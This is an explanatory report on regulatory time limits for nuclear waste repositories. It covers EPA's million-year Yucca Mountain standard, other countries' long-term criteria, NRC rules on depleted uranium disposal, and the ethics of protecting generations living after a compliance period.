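- The nearest potentially significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year. That adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years, which would hardly matter, but to 20 metres in a million years, which might change the rock enough to undermine the model.
- Small volcanoes erupted around the site in clusters about one million and four million years ago, so geologists can estimate how often such eruptions happen.
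- Groundwater takes thousands of years to travel from the repository to the RMEI. If an earthquake broke open packages 800,000 years from now, the resulting dose would still arrive within the period.

Unlike the 10,000-year limit, the million-year limit is therefore connected to the evidence. It can still exclude the peak dose, because a repository would pass if its dose reached 99 mrem in the final year of the period and kept rising afterward.

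The incentive to delay releases also remains in principle, but it is much weaker, because avoiding the 2008 limit altogether would require packages that contained the waste for a million years.

### How the first 10,000 years still shape the model

A million-year projection can be no more reliable than the list of events and processes in its model. EPA kept the two tests that DOE had used to shorten that list for the 10,000-year projection.

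The probability test lets DOE ignore any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. Some commenters wanted a threshold of 1 in 10 billion, because the compliance period had become a hundred times longer. EPA objected that the Earth is only about 4.6 billion years old, so an event that rare would probably never have happened in the planet's history. The mountain's rock is only about 10 million years old and could hold little evidence about such events.

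Other commenters wanted no threshold. They argued that the calculation already multiplies each event's dose by its probability, so very unlikely events would have little effect unless their consequences were enormous. This is mathematically correct, but EPA worried that the probabilities would be guesses and that the parties would spend the licensing hearing disputing them.

Under the significance test, which matters more here, DOE may leave out a likely event or process if doing so would not significantly change the projected doses in the first 10,000 years. DOE then uses the shortened list of events and processes for the whole million years. Applied strictly, the test would exclude any slow process that has no effect for 10,000 years but does great damage after 200,000.

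EPA saw the problem and listed four things that DOE must include in the later period whatever their early effect:

| Must be included | What DOE has to consider |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Damage to tunnels and packages, and any significant rise in the water table |
| Volcanic activity | Molten rock that enters the repository and damages packages |
| Climate change | More water flowing through the repository |
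| General corrosion | Gradual thinning of the packages and other engineered barriers |

The committee had named the first three. EPA added corrosion because it is certain to happen and is likely to be what finally opens the packages wide. EPA added the rise in the water table only in the final rule, after re-examining the committee's report, which put the likely maximum rise at about 20 metres. The repository would be about 300 metres above the water table, so such a rise would not flood it.

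EPA let DOE assume a constant climate from 10,000 years onward and asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to specify the values. NRC first proposed that between 13 and 64 millimetres of water a year would seep deep into the mountain. In 2009 it widened the range to between 10 and 100 millimetres, with a mean of 37. Each run of the model uses a single value from this range for the remaining 990,000 years.

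Some commenters objected that the real climate alternates between wet and dry, and that the repository might respond differently to a cycle than to its average. Others cited research suggesting that human-caused warming could delay the next ice age by about 500,000 years. EPA replied that nobody can predict when distant wet periods will come. The effect of a cycle would also depend on whether packages failed during a wet period or a dry one.

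EPA considered letting NRC add other processes that might significantly affect the peak dose, but decided against it so that DOE would know in advance what to cover. DOE did review everything it had left out and reported that none of it would matter after 10,000 years either. Some of the omitted processes were minor compared with corrosion, and others would weaken as the repository cooled. Including still others would spread the releases over a longer time and lower the peak.

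DOE's check is reassuring, but DOE is the applicant, and the rule does not require the check. If scientists discovered a slow process that mattered only after 10,000 years and was not among the four exceptions, EPA's rule would let DOE leave it out. The 10,000-year period therefore still affects the later projection, even though the court struck it down as the cutoff for compliance.

### Licensing and the project's current status

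The law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to match EPA's standard, so NRC had little choice about the limits. It adopted the 100 mrem limit, the mean and the four exceptions. NRC received more than 3,000 nearly identical objections and 16 individual submissions before its rule took effect in April 2009.

Nevada asked the D.C. Circuit to review EPA's new rule in October 2008 and later challenged NRC's version as well. The court put the cases on hold when licensing stalled, so no court has decided whether a looser limit after 10,000 years is "based upon and consistent with" the committee's advice. EPA would have a stronger case than in 2004, because its limit now applies at the time of peak dose and the committee did not prescribe a level. The screening of events is perhaps easier to challenge, since it still depends on effects in the first 10,000 years.

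The licensing process stopped for political reasons before NRC had applied the new limits in a final decision. The Obama administration opposed the project, and in March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw its application. NRC's licensing board refused, but NRC suspended the hearing in 2011, citing a lack of money. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered NRC to resume the process with its remaining funds, which were enough to finish the staff's safety review but not to hold the hearing.

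In October 2014, NRC staff published the part of the review that covers the period after closure. They found that DOE had shown a reasonable expectation of meeting the dose limits, including the one that runs to a million years. But in January 2015 they advised against authorising construction, because DOE lacked the necessary rights to the land and water and the environmental review was incomplete.

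The staff's finding is the closest thing to a decision under the 2008 standard, but it is not a licence. The licensing board agreed to hear nearly 300 objections to the application from Nevada and other parties, and has not decided them. Many concern the assumptions about corrosion and drip shields on which the projected doses depend.

The first Trump administration asked Congress for money to restart licensing, and Congress refused. In July 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported that the second Trump administration wanted to stop treating Yucca Mountain as the only repository and to store waste in states willing to accept it. The next day, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026) reported that five states were under consideration. The country had by then accumulated more than 95,000 metric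 tons of nuclear waste, while the Yucca Mountain design would hold 70,000.

The White House needs the agreement of Congress to carry out the plan, as Acharya (2026) noted in *Congress welcomes Trump’s nuclear waste plan*, and lawmakers welcomed the plan with some reservations. Portuondo (2026) reported in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* that Nevada's two Democratic senators prepared a bill in August to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. That month, Patteson (2026) wrote in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* that the site was unfinished and abandoned.

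EPA wrote the 2008 standard for Yucca Mountain alone and said that nobody should treat it as a precedent, so the million-year limit will not automatically apply if the waste goes to another site.

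## How other waste standards treat the distant future

EPA's million-year standard covers only Yucca Mountain, and regulators elsewhere differ on what to require after the period covered by a repository's main dose limit. Some require nothing more, while others apply a looser dose limit, limit something other than dose, or keep the original limit only as a guide. US rules for other sites mostly stop at 10,000 years, and a rule proposed in 2026 would stop there even for uranium waste that becomes more hazardous for over a million years.

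The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements limit the dose from a closed disposal site to 30 mrem a year, or the risk to about 1 in 100,000 a year. The agency warns that uncertainty may eventually become too large for these criteria to guide a decision, but it does not say when. The ICRP, the expert body behind the 100 mrem public limit, advises against treating calculated doses as forecasts of harm beyond several hundred years, but still considers them useful for testing whether a repository is acceptable.

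| Country | Main test | What applies later |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 mrem/yr in expected conditions, for 1 million years | No numerical limit |
| Switzerland | 10 mrem/yr in likely conditions, for 1 million years | Doses not much above natural radiation |
| Finland | 10 mrem/yr, for at least several thousand years | Limits on the yearly release of each substance |
| France | 25 mrem/yr, for at least 10,000 years | The same figure, as a reference value |
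| Sweden | Risk of 1 in a million per year (about 1.4 mrem/yr), for about 100,000 years | The calculated risk, weighed with other evidence |
| UK | Risk of 1 in a million per year, as a guide | The same guide, with no fixed end |

The doses in the table are not directly comparable. Germany and Switzerland apply their dose limits to each likely course of events, whereas Sweden and the UK multiply the harm from each possible event by its probability. Countries also make different assumptions about who is exposed.

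### A million years in Germany and Switzerland

Germany's 2020 ordinance on repository safety sets an assessment period of one million years. If the repository develops as the operator expects, nobody may receive more than 1 mrem a year from it. For less likely developments, the limit is 10 mrem. EPA allows 100 mrem a year at Yucca Mountain for most of the same period.

The ordinance also limits how much radioactive material may escape from the repository's most important barriers in expected conditions. No more than one part in 10,000 may escape over the whole million years, and no more than one part in a billion in any single year. For a repository holding 10,000 tonnes of this material, the limits would be one tonne in total and 10 grams a year. Releasing 10 grams every year would add up to 10 tonnes, so the average annual release can be at most a tenth of the yearly maximum.

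These limits do not depend on assumptions about where people will live or what they will eat. They also make it harder for a repository to comply by delaying a release, because a large release in the year 900,000 counts as much as one in the year 9,000. Germany has no numerical limit after a million years, but few waste packages could plausibly be designed just to outlast that date.

Switzerland's guideline for deep repositories also covers a million years. It limits doses to 10 mrem a year in likely scenarios and the risk from less likely ones to 1 in a million per year. For the period beyond a million years, the operator must still estimate the range of possible doses in the region, which should not be much higher than people's exposure to natural radiation.

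This later test is much looser than the 10 mrem limit and resembles EPA's abandoned plan to base a limit on natural radiation in Colorado. But Switzerland applies the comparison only after a million years, whereas EPA would have applied it after 10,000.

### Finland's switch from doses to releases

Finland limits doses only for as long as it thinks regulators can assess them reliably, which its rules put at at least several thousand years. During that time, the most exposed people may receive up to 10 mrem a year. Afterwards the regulator, STUK, limits how much of each radioactive substance may reach the living environment each year.

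STUK states these limits in gigabecquerels (GBq). One gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second. The last column converts the limits into mass.

| Substance | Yearly release limit | Approximate mass |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 0.03 GBq | 0.013 grams |
| Neptunium-237 | 0.1 GBq | 4 grams |
| Iodine-129 | 0.1 GBq | 15 grams |
| Technetium-99 | 3 GBq | 5 grams |

The operator divides the release of each substance by its limit and adds up the results, and the total must stay below one. Suppose a repository released 1.5 GBq of technetium-99 and 0.06 GBq of iodine-129 a year. Each release would be within its own limit, but the total would be 0.5 plus 0.6, or 1.1, so the repository would fail.

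Limiting releases avoids having to guess about farming and wells in the distant future. STUK set the limits so that the effects of releases would be at most comparable to those of natural radioactive substances. But a gram of iodine does more harm in a small well than in the Baltic Sea, so the National Academies' objection to EPA's containment requirement, that a release limit does not show how much harm a release would do, applies here too.

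Finland also lets operators average releases over up to 1,000 years. If 50 GBq of iodine-129 escaped in one year and none escaped in the next 999, the average would be 0.05 GBq a year, half the limit. Slow movement through rock would probably spread out such a release, but the limit itself does not prevent a short, high dose.

#### The 2026 operating licence

On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government licensed the company Posiva to operate a repository at Olkiluoto, on the country's west coast. It is the world's first repository for used fuel to receive an operating licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence runs to the end of 2070 and covers fuel from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa power plants, as Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reported.

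Posiva plans to seal the fuel, which contains about 6,500 tonnes of uranium, in some 3,300 copper canisters and place them 430 metres below the surface in 1.9-billion-year-old rock. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives these figures and an expected start of disposal in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reports that no opening date has been set and that Posiva must first finish its commissioning tests and get STUK's approval of them.

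STUK had announced in August that the facility met the safety requirements for a licence. Its review covered both operations and long-term geological safety, and STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Posiva's safety case, the evidence and arguments that the repository is safe, extends as far as a million years ahead. STUK's finding means it accepted Posiva's argument that the repository meets the long-term requirements, including the release limits.

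STUK also proposed that Posiva carry out a safety assessment within ten years and update its long-term safety case once the repository is running. This gives Finland several decades to learn from the first canisters and tunnels while it can still change the design, but it cannot use the updates to test how copper behaves over 100,000 years.

Finland's release limits may change because its parliament approved a new Nuclear Energy Act in 2026 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026).

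### Limits that become guides

France's 2008 safety guide for deep disposal limits doses in the expected case to 25 mrem a year for at least 10,000 years. After that, 25 mrem becomes a reference value. The operator still calculates doses and compares them with it, but can support the comparison with less precise arguments about how the rock and the barriers will behave. A projected dose of 30 mrem in the year 200,000 would need an explanation but would not automatically disqualify the repository.

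Sweden's rules limit the risk of cancer or hereditary damage from a repository to 1 in a million per year for the people at greatest risk. For spent fuel, regulators expect the risk analysis to cover at least about 100,000 years, roughly one ice-age cycle. It should continue for as long as it provides useful information about how to improve the repository, up to a million years.

Swedish regulators do not consider a strict comparison with the risk limit meaningful beyond 100,000 years. For that period, they weigh the calculated risk together with other evidence, such as whether the canisters and clay still work and how much material is moving through the rock. If the calculated risk is above the limit, they expect the applicant to explain the cause and describe possible improvements.

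Swedish guidance also warns about "risk dilution", in which uncertainty about when something will happen makes it look less dangerous. Suppose one canister is certain to fail sometime in the next million years and will then expose people to 10,000 mrem a year for 1,000 years. If every date is equally likely, the chance that the exposure is under way in any particular year is about 1 in 1,000. The expected dose in any year is then only about 10 mrem, although some people will receive 10,000 mrem a year.

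The mean dose used at Yucca Mountain can hide a short exposure in the same way. EPA's longer compliance period does not solve this problem, and the mean dilutes the exposure more when its possible dates span a longer time.

The UK standard does not change at a set date. Once a repository is no longer under regulatory control, the environment agencies expect the yearly risk to be consistent with a guidance level of 1 in a million, which they do not treat as an absolute limit. The developer must justify how far into the future its assessment extends.

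A guide lets regulators use a weak projection without treating it as precise. It also gives them a great deal of discretion, so opponents of a repository may find it hard to show that a regulator has broken the rule. This could be a particular problem in the US, where opponents can challenge a licence application in a formal hearing and then in court.

### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The US has one operating deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. It opened in 1999 and lies about 650 metres down in a thick layer of salt. It takes transuranic waste from the weapons programme, such as tools and sludge contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium.

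EPA applies its general standard, Part 191, to WIPP, so DOE has to show compliance for 10,000 years. The standard sets no limit on releases or doses after that, although most of the plutonium-239 will not yet have decayed.

Salt slowly closes around the waste and lets very little water through, so DOE expects almost all releases to come from people drilling into the repository. The area has a lot of oil and gas. EPA requires DOE to assume that future drillers will not know about the waste and will drill as often as people in the region did over the past 100 years.

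EPA uses an agreed assumption about human behaviour for drilling, as it does for diets at Yucca Mountain. The assumed drilling rate has risen since the 1990s because the local oil industry has grown. A few decades of drilling can therefore raise the releases projected over thousands of years, and a later fall in oil production could reduce them.

EPA reviews WIPP's compliance every five years while the repository operates, so it can take new drilling data into account. The reviews do not change when the 10,000-year period ends.

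### Which standard would apply to a new US repository

Part 191 would also be the default standard for spent fuel at a new US site, because it applies to repositories for spent fuel, high-level waste and transuranic waste anywhere except Yucca Mountain. A new repository would have to meet the containment requirement and a dose limit of 15 mrem a year, both for 10,000 years. In an August 2026 letter to NRC, the American Nuclear Society (2026), a professional association, still described Part 191 as the rule EPA uses to regulate transuranic waste.

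If the government moved the waste planned for Yucca Mountain to another state, no dose limit would protect people living near the new site after 10,000 years. A repository projected to start exposing them to 400 mrem a year 12,000 years after disposal could pass the dose test there but would fail at Yucca Mountain.

NRC's general licensing rules, which date from 1983, would add some protection because they test individual barriers:

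- The waste packages must contain substantially all of the waste for a period that NRC sets between 300 and 1,000 years.
- After that, the engineered barriers may release no more than one part in 100,000 a year of each substance present at 1,000 years, with an exception for very small quantities.
- Before any waste arrives, groundwater must take at least 1,000 years to travel from the edge of the disturbed rock to the boundary where the release limits apply.

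The NRC can approve different values for a particular site. The groundwater requirement tests the rock even if the waste packages last longer than 10,000 years, whereas the dose limit may not. But a 1,000-year travel time does little to contain neptunium, which barely decays in that time.

A state that wanted a longer period under Part 191 could not use Nevada's best legal argument, because Congress did not tie that standard to the National Academies' advice. The state would probably have to argue that stopping at 10,000 years was irrational, a claim the D.C. Circuit left undecided in 2004.

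EPA could also revise Part 191 before anyone chooses a site. The Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which the energy secretary set up, recommended in 2012 that EPA and NRC write new general standards early in the search. This would avoid one weakness of the Yucca Mountain process. EPA wrote that standard after Congress had picked the site and DOE had studied it for years, when anyone proposing a limit could roughly work out whether the repository would pass.

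### Uranium waste that becomes more hazardous

The US disposes of its less dangerous radioactive waste, called low-level waste, at shallow sites, usually within 30 metres of the surface. The NRC wrote the main rule for these sites, Part 61, in 1982. It sorts the waste into Classes A, B and C, with Class A the least hazardous, and bases the concentration limits on a dose of 500 mrem a year to someone who unknowingly moves onto the site.

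The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that most low-level waste would decay within a few centuries. Operators may rely on guards and land controls for only 100 years after closure. Class C waste, the most concentrated class allowed in near-surface disposal, needs deeper burial or a barrier designed to keep people out for 500 years.

Depleted uranium does not fit this plan. It remains after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235 for reactor fuel, and it consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which has a half-life of 4.5 billion years. Processing has also removed most of the substances uranium decays into, but these slowly build up again after burial. Uranium-238 eventually produces uranium-234, which decays into thorium-230 and then radium-226. Radium-226 decays into radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses.

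The table shows how much radium-226 would be present, as a share of the level it eventually approaches. One column is for waste that starts as pure uranium-238. The other is for waste that also starts with uranium-234, with a fifth of the uranium-238's radioactivity, a ratio chosen for illustration.

| Time after burial | Pure uranium-238 | With some uranium-234 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.03% |
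| 10,000 years | 0.08% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 years | 9% | 19% |
| 1 million years | 91% | 93% |

The early values depend heavily on the starting mixture, but in both cases nearly all of the radium appears after 10,000 years. At Yucca Mountain, a delay in the release gives some of the waste time to decay, whereas with depleted uranium, a delay of this length gives the radium more time to build up.

Erosion that would hardly affect a repository 400 metres down could expose waste buried a few metres below the surface. The operator of a shallow disposal site therefore has to consider how the land will change, as well as how the covers and containers will age.

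### NRC's long search for a compliance period

Part 61 did not specify how many years an operator's analysis had to cover. NRC's *Integrated Low-Level Radioactive Waste Disposal*, a draft rule, reports that one state required an analysis covering 500 years, while another required one that reached the peak dose, which in practice meant a million years, or 2,000 times as long. The first state had some reason to use a shorter period, because it accepted only Class A waste at a site where the groundwater was not drinkable.

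In 1997 an NRC advisory committee warned that shallow sites might receive much more uranium than the agency had expected, and that doses might peak only after a very long time. The commissioners took up the problem in October 2005, during a case about a planned enrichment plant. According to the American Nuclear Society, they told NRC's staff to consider whether such large quantities of depleted uranium required changing the waste classes. The tables in Part 61 set no limit for uranium, so it counted as Class A by default.

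NRC then changed its mind about the compliance period more than once. An earlier staff draft from NRC defended 10,000 years, but the proposal that NRC published in March 2015 used 1,000. Slides by NRC set out the 2015 proposal's three stages for protecting the public:

| Time after closure | Requirement in the 2015 proposal |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 years | No more than 25 mrem/yr |
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | Minimise doses, with a goal of 500 mrem/yr or whatever level is reasonably achievable |
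| After 10,000 years | Minimise releases as far as reasonably achievable |

The middle stage's goal of 500 mrem was twenty times the limit for the first 1,000 years and five times EPA's later limit for Yucca Mountain. An operator could also argue that meeting the goal would be too expensive or technically impossible, so it was not a firm limit.

NRC received about 2,400 comment letters, most of them form letters. Its staff submitted a revised rule in 2016, but the commissioners sent it back in 2017 for changes and another round of public comment. In 2022 they agreed to combine it with a rule on greater-than-Class-C waste, which by default has to go to a deep repository. The staff sent the commissioners a combined draft on 29 May 2024, according to NRC.

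#### The reasoning in the 2024 draft

The 2024 draft would make the compliance period depend on the waste. A site would have to meet a limit of 25 mrem a year for 1,000 years, or for 10,000 years if it planned to take significant quantities of long-lived substances. The draft defines a significant quantity as one that could exceed the safety limits if released, and gives 10 metric tons or more of depleted uranium as an example.

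This is a sensible reason to use a short period at some sites. If most of the hazard decays within 1,000 years and the rest could not exceed the limits even if it all escaped later, a longer test would add nothing. A short period chosen this way does not create an incentive to delay releases.

NRC's case for stopping at 10,000 years is weaker. The staff wrote that depleted uranium takes about 10,000 years or longer to come within a factor of ten of its peak concentration of radioactive substances, and that 1,000 years would probably miss too much of the growth. This shows why 1,000 years is too short, but it also suggests that the hazard could be several times higher after the limit ends than while it applies.

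The draft would require the operator to analyse how the site would behave after 10,000 years and to show that it had reduced releases as far as reasonably achievable. If the result was poor, the regulator could restrict what the site accepted. EPA's 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain required less than this.

NRC staff decided against a dose limit for this period because they thought the projections would be too uncertain to justify such precision. They also set no end date, since projected doses would peak at different times at different sites and an operator might not need to calculate anything after the peak. Leaving out the end date avoids one arbitrary date, but without a dose limit, an operator could still comply with a very high projected dose if reducing it would be unreasonably expensive.

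Many other countries rely less on long projections for shallow disposal. Almost every country that NRC examined either bans long-lived waste from shallow sites or restricts how much of it those sites may take, usually with fixed limits on concentration. A concentration limit can be too strict for a very dry site and too lenient for a wet one, but it prevents the largest distant doses by keeping the waste out, so the regulator does not need to know exactly when those doses would occur.

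### The 2026 proposal

NRC announced its new proposal in June 2026, as part of a wider rule revision that President Trump had ordered. The proposal would keep the compliance periods of 1,000 and 10,000 years. For sites with significant long-lived waste, it would also require "potentially more qualitative" analyses of the period after 10,000 years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026).

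A qualitative analysis might explain, without calculating a dose, why a thick clay cover should keep water away from the waste. This could be less misleading than a precise number based on poor data. But without a dose estimate, it would be harder to compare two sites or to notice that a small change in one assumption had greatly increased the risk.

The American Nuclear Society supported the revision but objected to wording that would require operators to demonstrate that an intruder "will not" receive more than 500 mrem a year. It argued that nobody can be so certain about how people will behave thousands of years from now, and suggested that operators instead project the dose under stated assumptions and compare it with the limit. This change would describe the evidence more accurately without necessarily weakening the limit. The society also suggested that operators need only show a "low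 likelihood" of anyone disturbing the waste, which would relax the requirement unless NRC defined how low.

The proposal would also let some greater-than-Class-C waste go to shallow sites and more concentrated waste go to new "specialized land disposal facilities". It would not apply to high-level waste, which must still go to a deep repository, according to NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (2026). But NRC staff said at the meeting that the new facilities could probably take transuranic waste and waste from any future reprocessing of spent fuel.

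The proposal could change which time limit applies to transuranic waste. Part 191 caps total releases from this waste for 10,000 years, but the proposal would treat some of it as low-level waste. The American Nuclear Society asked NRC to explain whether EPA's requirements would still apply, and to get EPA's agreement before finishing the rule. A timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a nuclear policy group, lists 15 December 2026 as the final rule's publication date.

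## Duties to people who live after the compliance period

A limit that ends at 10,000 years protects somebody who drinks from a well in year 9,999, but not somebody who drinks from it two years later. Geologists can say how far ahead they can model the site, but not how much protection the later person deserves. Some writers on nuclear waste think we owe future people the same protection we expect for ourselves. Others think our duties weaken with distance, and EPA argued in 2008 for protection roughly as good as ours. Under all three positions, some duty remains after any given date, so none of them justifies having no limit after 10,000 years.

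### Equal protection

The National Academies' committee cited a principle of fairness between generations, under which risks to future people should be no greater than the risks people would accept today. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes this among its nine principles of radioactive waste management. Another forbids "undue burdens" on future generations, which mainly means that the people who produce waste should deal with it themselves. The US has also joined a treaty whose members must try to avoid foreseeable effects on future generations that are greater than those they permit for their own generation.

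In its 2001 rule, EPA wrote that "we should not knowingly impose burdens on future generations" that we would refuse to bear, but the rule set no dose limit after 10,000 years.

The principle does not specify which of today's risks is the benchmark. People now accept up to 15 mrem a year from one repository and up to 100 mrem from all man-made sources, and EPA later used that ambiguity. MacLean and Brown describe a different benchmark, a "neutral" policy that leaves future people at no greater risk than if nobody had produced the waste. EPA's 1985 comparison of a repository with unmined uranium ore resembles this test. In a broader version, a policy is neutral if it preserves equal opportunity between generations. The present generation might then be able to make up for an added risk by leaving later generations other advantages. MacLean and Brown report that even people who accepted neutrality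 disagreed about what it required.

### Who benefits from the waste

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2015) argued in *Environmental Risk and the Iron Triangle* that industry, government and their contractors had promoted Yucca Mountain while ignoring important ethical problems. In another article, which the campaign group Public Citizen quoted in its comments to EPA, she objected that EPA's two limits gave more protection to us than to our descendants, although we profit from the power plants and they do not.

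If the people who benefit from nuclear power should bear its risks, later generations arguably deserve a stricter dose limit than we do. Neil Chapman and Charles McCombie, whom EPA quoted in 2005, found this argument in Swiss radiation rules. They also noted the counterargument that later generations benefit too, through technical advances, unburned fossil fuel and lower greenhouse gas emissions. Such benefits are plausible for the next few centuries, but much harder to show for the year 400,000. They would also be spread across the world, while the highest doses would go to a few people living near Yucca Mountain.

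Chapman and McCombie added that countries already leave uranium mining waste at the surface, where nobody can guarantee permanent control, and so implicitly accept less protection for future people. Governments therefore do not consistently protect future people as well as present ones, but a critic could answer that they should.

In her 1993 book *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette opposed permanent burial and proposed monitored storage from which later people could retrieve the waste. In 1995, a committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, favored burial because storage would commit later societies to guarding the waste, which they might neglect. Burial spares later people that work but takes away much of their choice about what to do with the waste.

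*Kunskapsläget på kärnavfallsområdet 1998* (1999), a report by KASAM, the Swedish government's advisory council on nuclear waste, describes a compromise the council reached in 1987. Under that compromise, a repository should make later controls and repairs unnecessary but not impossible.

### Duties that weaken with distance

DOE asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a separate body from the National Academies, how to balance the interests of different generations. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Deciding for the Future* (1997) proposes four principles:

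- Trustee: every generation must protect the interests of future generations.
- Sustainability: no generation should deprive later ones of the chance of a comparable quality of life.
- Chain of obligation: each generation's main duty is to the living and the generations that follow, and "near-term concrete hazards" take priority over "long-term hypothetical hazards".
- Precaution: nobody should risk irreversible or catastrophic harm without a compelling need.

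The chain of obligation relies on what the panel called a "rolling present", in which each generation gives the next the skills and resources to deal with the problems it inherits, and the next reconsiders earlier decisions. The panel thought a known risk to workers cleaning up a site could therefore count for more than a possible exposure many generations later.

The panel admitted that the chain of obligation tends to overlook "time bombs", hazards that threaten nobody soon but seriously harm people later. A repository with a late peak dose could be one. For thousands of years, each generation would find the packages sealed and have little reason to act, and digging up the waste would become harder once the tunnels were closed. The panel therefore said that nobody should use the chain of obligation without the other principles.

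The precautionary principle would count against a repository design with catastrophic doses, however late they came, but not against the one DOE projected in 2008, with median doses of about 1 mrem a year.

The Nuclear Energy Institute told EPA that a million-year standard violated the chain of obligation, because it put speculation about people 25,000 generations away ahead of the present need for a disposal site. Another commenter, Nancy Myers, replied that the long-term hazard was real and inevitable. She was right that some waste will eventually escape, but the size of the dose is much less certain. Nevada argued that the panel had favoured the present only where protecting the future would do the present an injustice, and that EPA had not identified any such injustice.

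DOE asked the panel to compare the next two to four generations with people living 500 or 1,000 years from now. On that scale, the years 9,000 and 11,000 are both in the distant future, and the principles give no reason to protect people in one but not the other.

#### The Swedish principles

EPA also cited KASAM, which had proposed three levels of duty. EPA summarised them as follows:

| Period | What the present generation owes |
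|---|---|
| Next 150 years or so | A quality of life equal to its own |
| Following 150 years or so | The means to satisfy basic needs |
| After that | No threat to the possibility of life |

The duty changes at about 150 and 300 years. If these changes justified a looser dose limit, they would justify it almost 10,000 years earlier than EPA allowed it.

KASAM itself drew a stricter conclusion. Its 2004 report, as quoted in Nevada's comments to EPA, says a repository must protect people for hundreds of thousands of years, or for as long as the waste is hazardous. The council reasoned that we cannot know whether later societies will have the knowledge or technology to control the waste, so the repository has to be safe even if they do not. Because the council's weakest duty has no end date, it may demand more of a repository than a strict limit that expires.

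Nevada also claimed that the 1998 report contained none of the ideas for which EPA had cited it. This goes too far, because KASAM wrote in the report that our ability to take moral responsibility declines "on a sliding scale". But the council was describing how little we can foresee, and did not say that people in the distant future matter less.

At a hearing in Las Vegas, Craig Walton of the Nevada Center for Public Ethics accused EPA of assuming that moral responsibility shrinks because predictions become less certain. He said that murder will not be only 93 per cent wrong in a hundred years. Walton had also counted about 52 works on duties to future generations in the literature review behind the public administration academy's principles. Of these, 44 accepted such duties and eight were undecided.

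EPA answered that it had never denied the duty, and that people disagreed only about its nature, how long it lasts and how to fulfil it. Walton's count does not settle those questions, since a writer can accept a duty to future people and still think it weaker than a duty to the living.

### EPA's case for "comparable" protection

In 2008 EPA argued that fairness does not require the same limit at all times. It said its two limits, 15 and 100 mrem a year, offered "comparable, if not identical" protection. By EPA's own risk estimate, however, 100 mrem a year is nearly seven times as dangerous as 15.

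EPA defended the word "comparable" on the grounds that it used today's public limit for the later period. EPA also said that public rulemaking was the accepted way to make the social judgement that the National Academies had left open.

In a footnote to its response to comments, EPA wrote that it was not reasonable to view a projected 100 mrem in the extreme far future as comparable to 100 mrem received today. If the two are not comparable, today's public limit cannot show that the later limit is fair. EPA probably meant that a projection so far ahead does not reliably predict the dose anyone will receive. That reading makes its position consistent, but the case for the looser limit then depends on the quality of the models, not on a view about fairness.

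EPA also reasoned from international guidance, under which regulators may approve a repository even if its projected doses eventually exceed the original limit. EPA argued that if this is fair, a higher fixed limit can be fair too. The comparison is only partly sound, because under the guidance the original limit remains a benchmark and regulators must weigh any excess against other evidence, whereas EPA replaced the benchmark with a higher limit. EPA's later limit is stricter in one respect, however, because a repository that exceeds it automatically fails.

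DOE made a different fairness argument, warning that a very low limit could block geological disposal altogether and so leave later generations with waste that the present one had a duty to deal with. This is a good reason to avoid a limit that no repository could meet, but it was a weak argument at Yucca Mountain, where DOE's own projected doses were far below 15 mrem.

### Three reasons to give later harm less weight

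The National Academy of Public Administration justified favouring the near term by citing a "natural" tendency to do so and adding that distant harms are more uncertain, less likely to happen and more likely to be corrected. These reasons apply differently to a repository.

Someone with a pure time preference gives a harm less weight merely because it comes later, even if it is certain and nobody can prevent it. People often think this way about their own lives, but they usually suffer the harms they postpone. A generation that puts off a radiation dose passes it to somebody else.

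Uncertainty is a better reason to give later harm less weight, because a 10 per cent chance of a death is less bad than a certain death. However, DOE's mean dose already weights each possible future by its probability, so reducing it for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice. A regulator could still fairly reduce it somewhat because, as Robert Fri pointed out, nobody may be using the water.

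Later people might also filter the water or cure the cancers it causes. If they had a 90 per cent chance of preventing each death, a regulator could give the projected deaths a tenth of their full weight. But people can filter the water only if they know it is contaminated. EPA pointed out in 2008 that the repository might hold its waste for hundreds of generations who did not know about it, and then expose people who were equally unaware. The standard is also based on today's technology, so it does not count future cures.

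A hard cutoff gives harm its full weight until the last day of the compliance period and no weight afterwards. None of the three reasons changes that quickly. If there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody is using the well and a 20 per cent chance that they cannot prevent the harm, the harm has a weight of one-tenth, which would be practically the same in the years 9,999 and 10,001. Navin Nayak of the US Public Interest Research Group told EPA that even its two-limit proposal had a "sheer cliff" at 10,000 years. The change at that point was larger under the 2001 rule, which had no limit after 10,000 years.

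Rules often need sharp lines, but that need justifies a truncated compliance period less well than it justifies a voting age of 18. A voting age is useful even though nobody matures overnight, and it excludes people only until they reach it, whereas people born after the compliance period never get its protection. A sharp line also does less damage when little of the risk falls after it, but at Yucca Mountain much of the risk fell after the compliance period.

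### Discounting lives

Economists commonly express a preference for the present as a yearly discount rate. If the rate is r, a harm t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. At 3 per cent, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of a death today.

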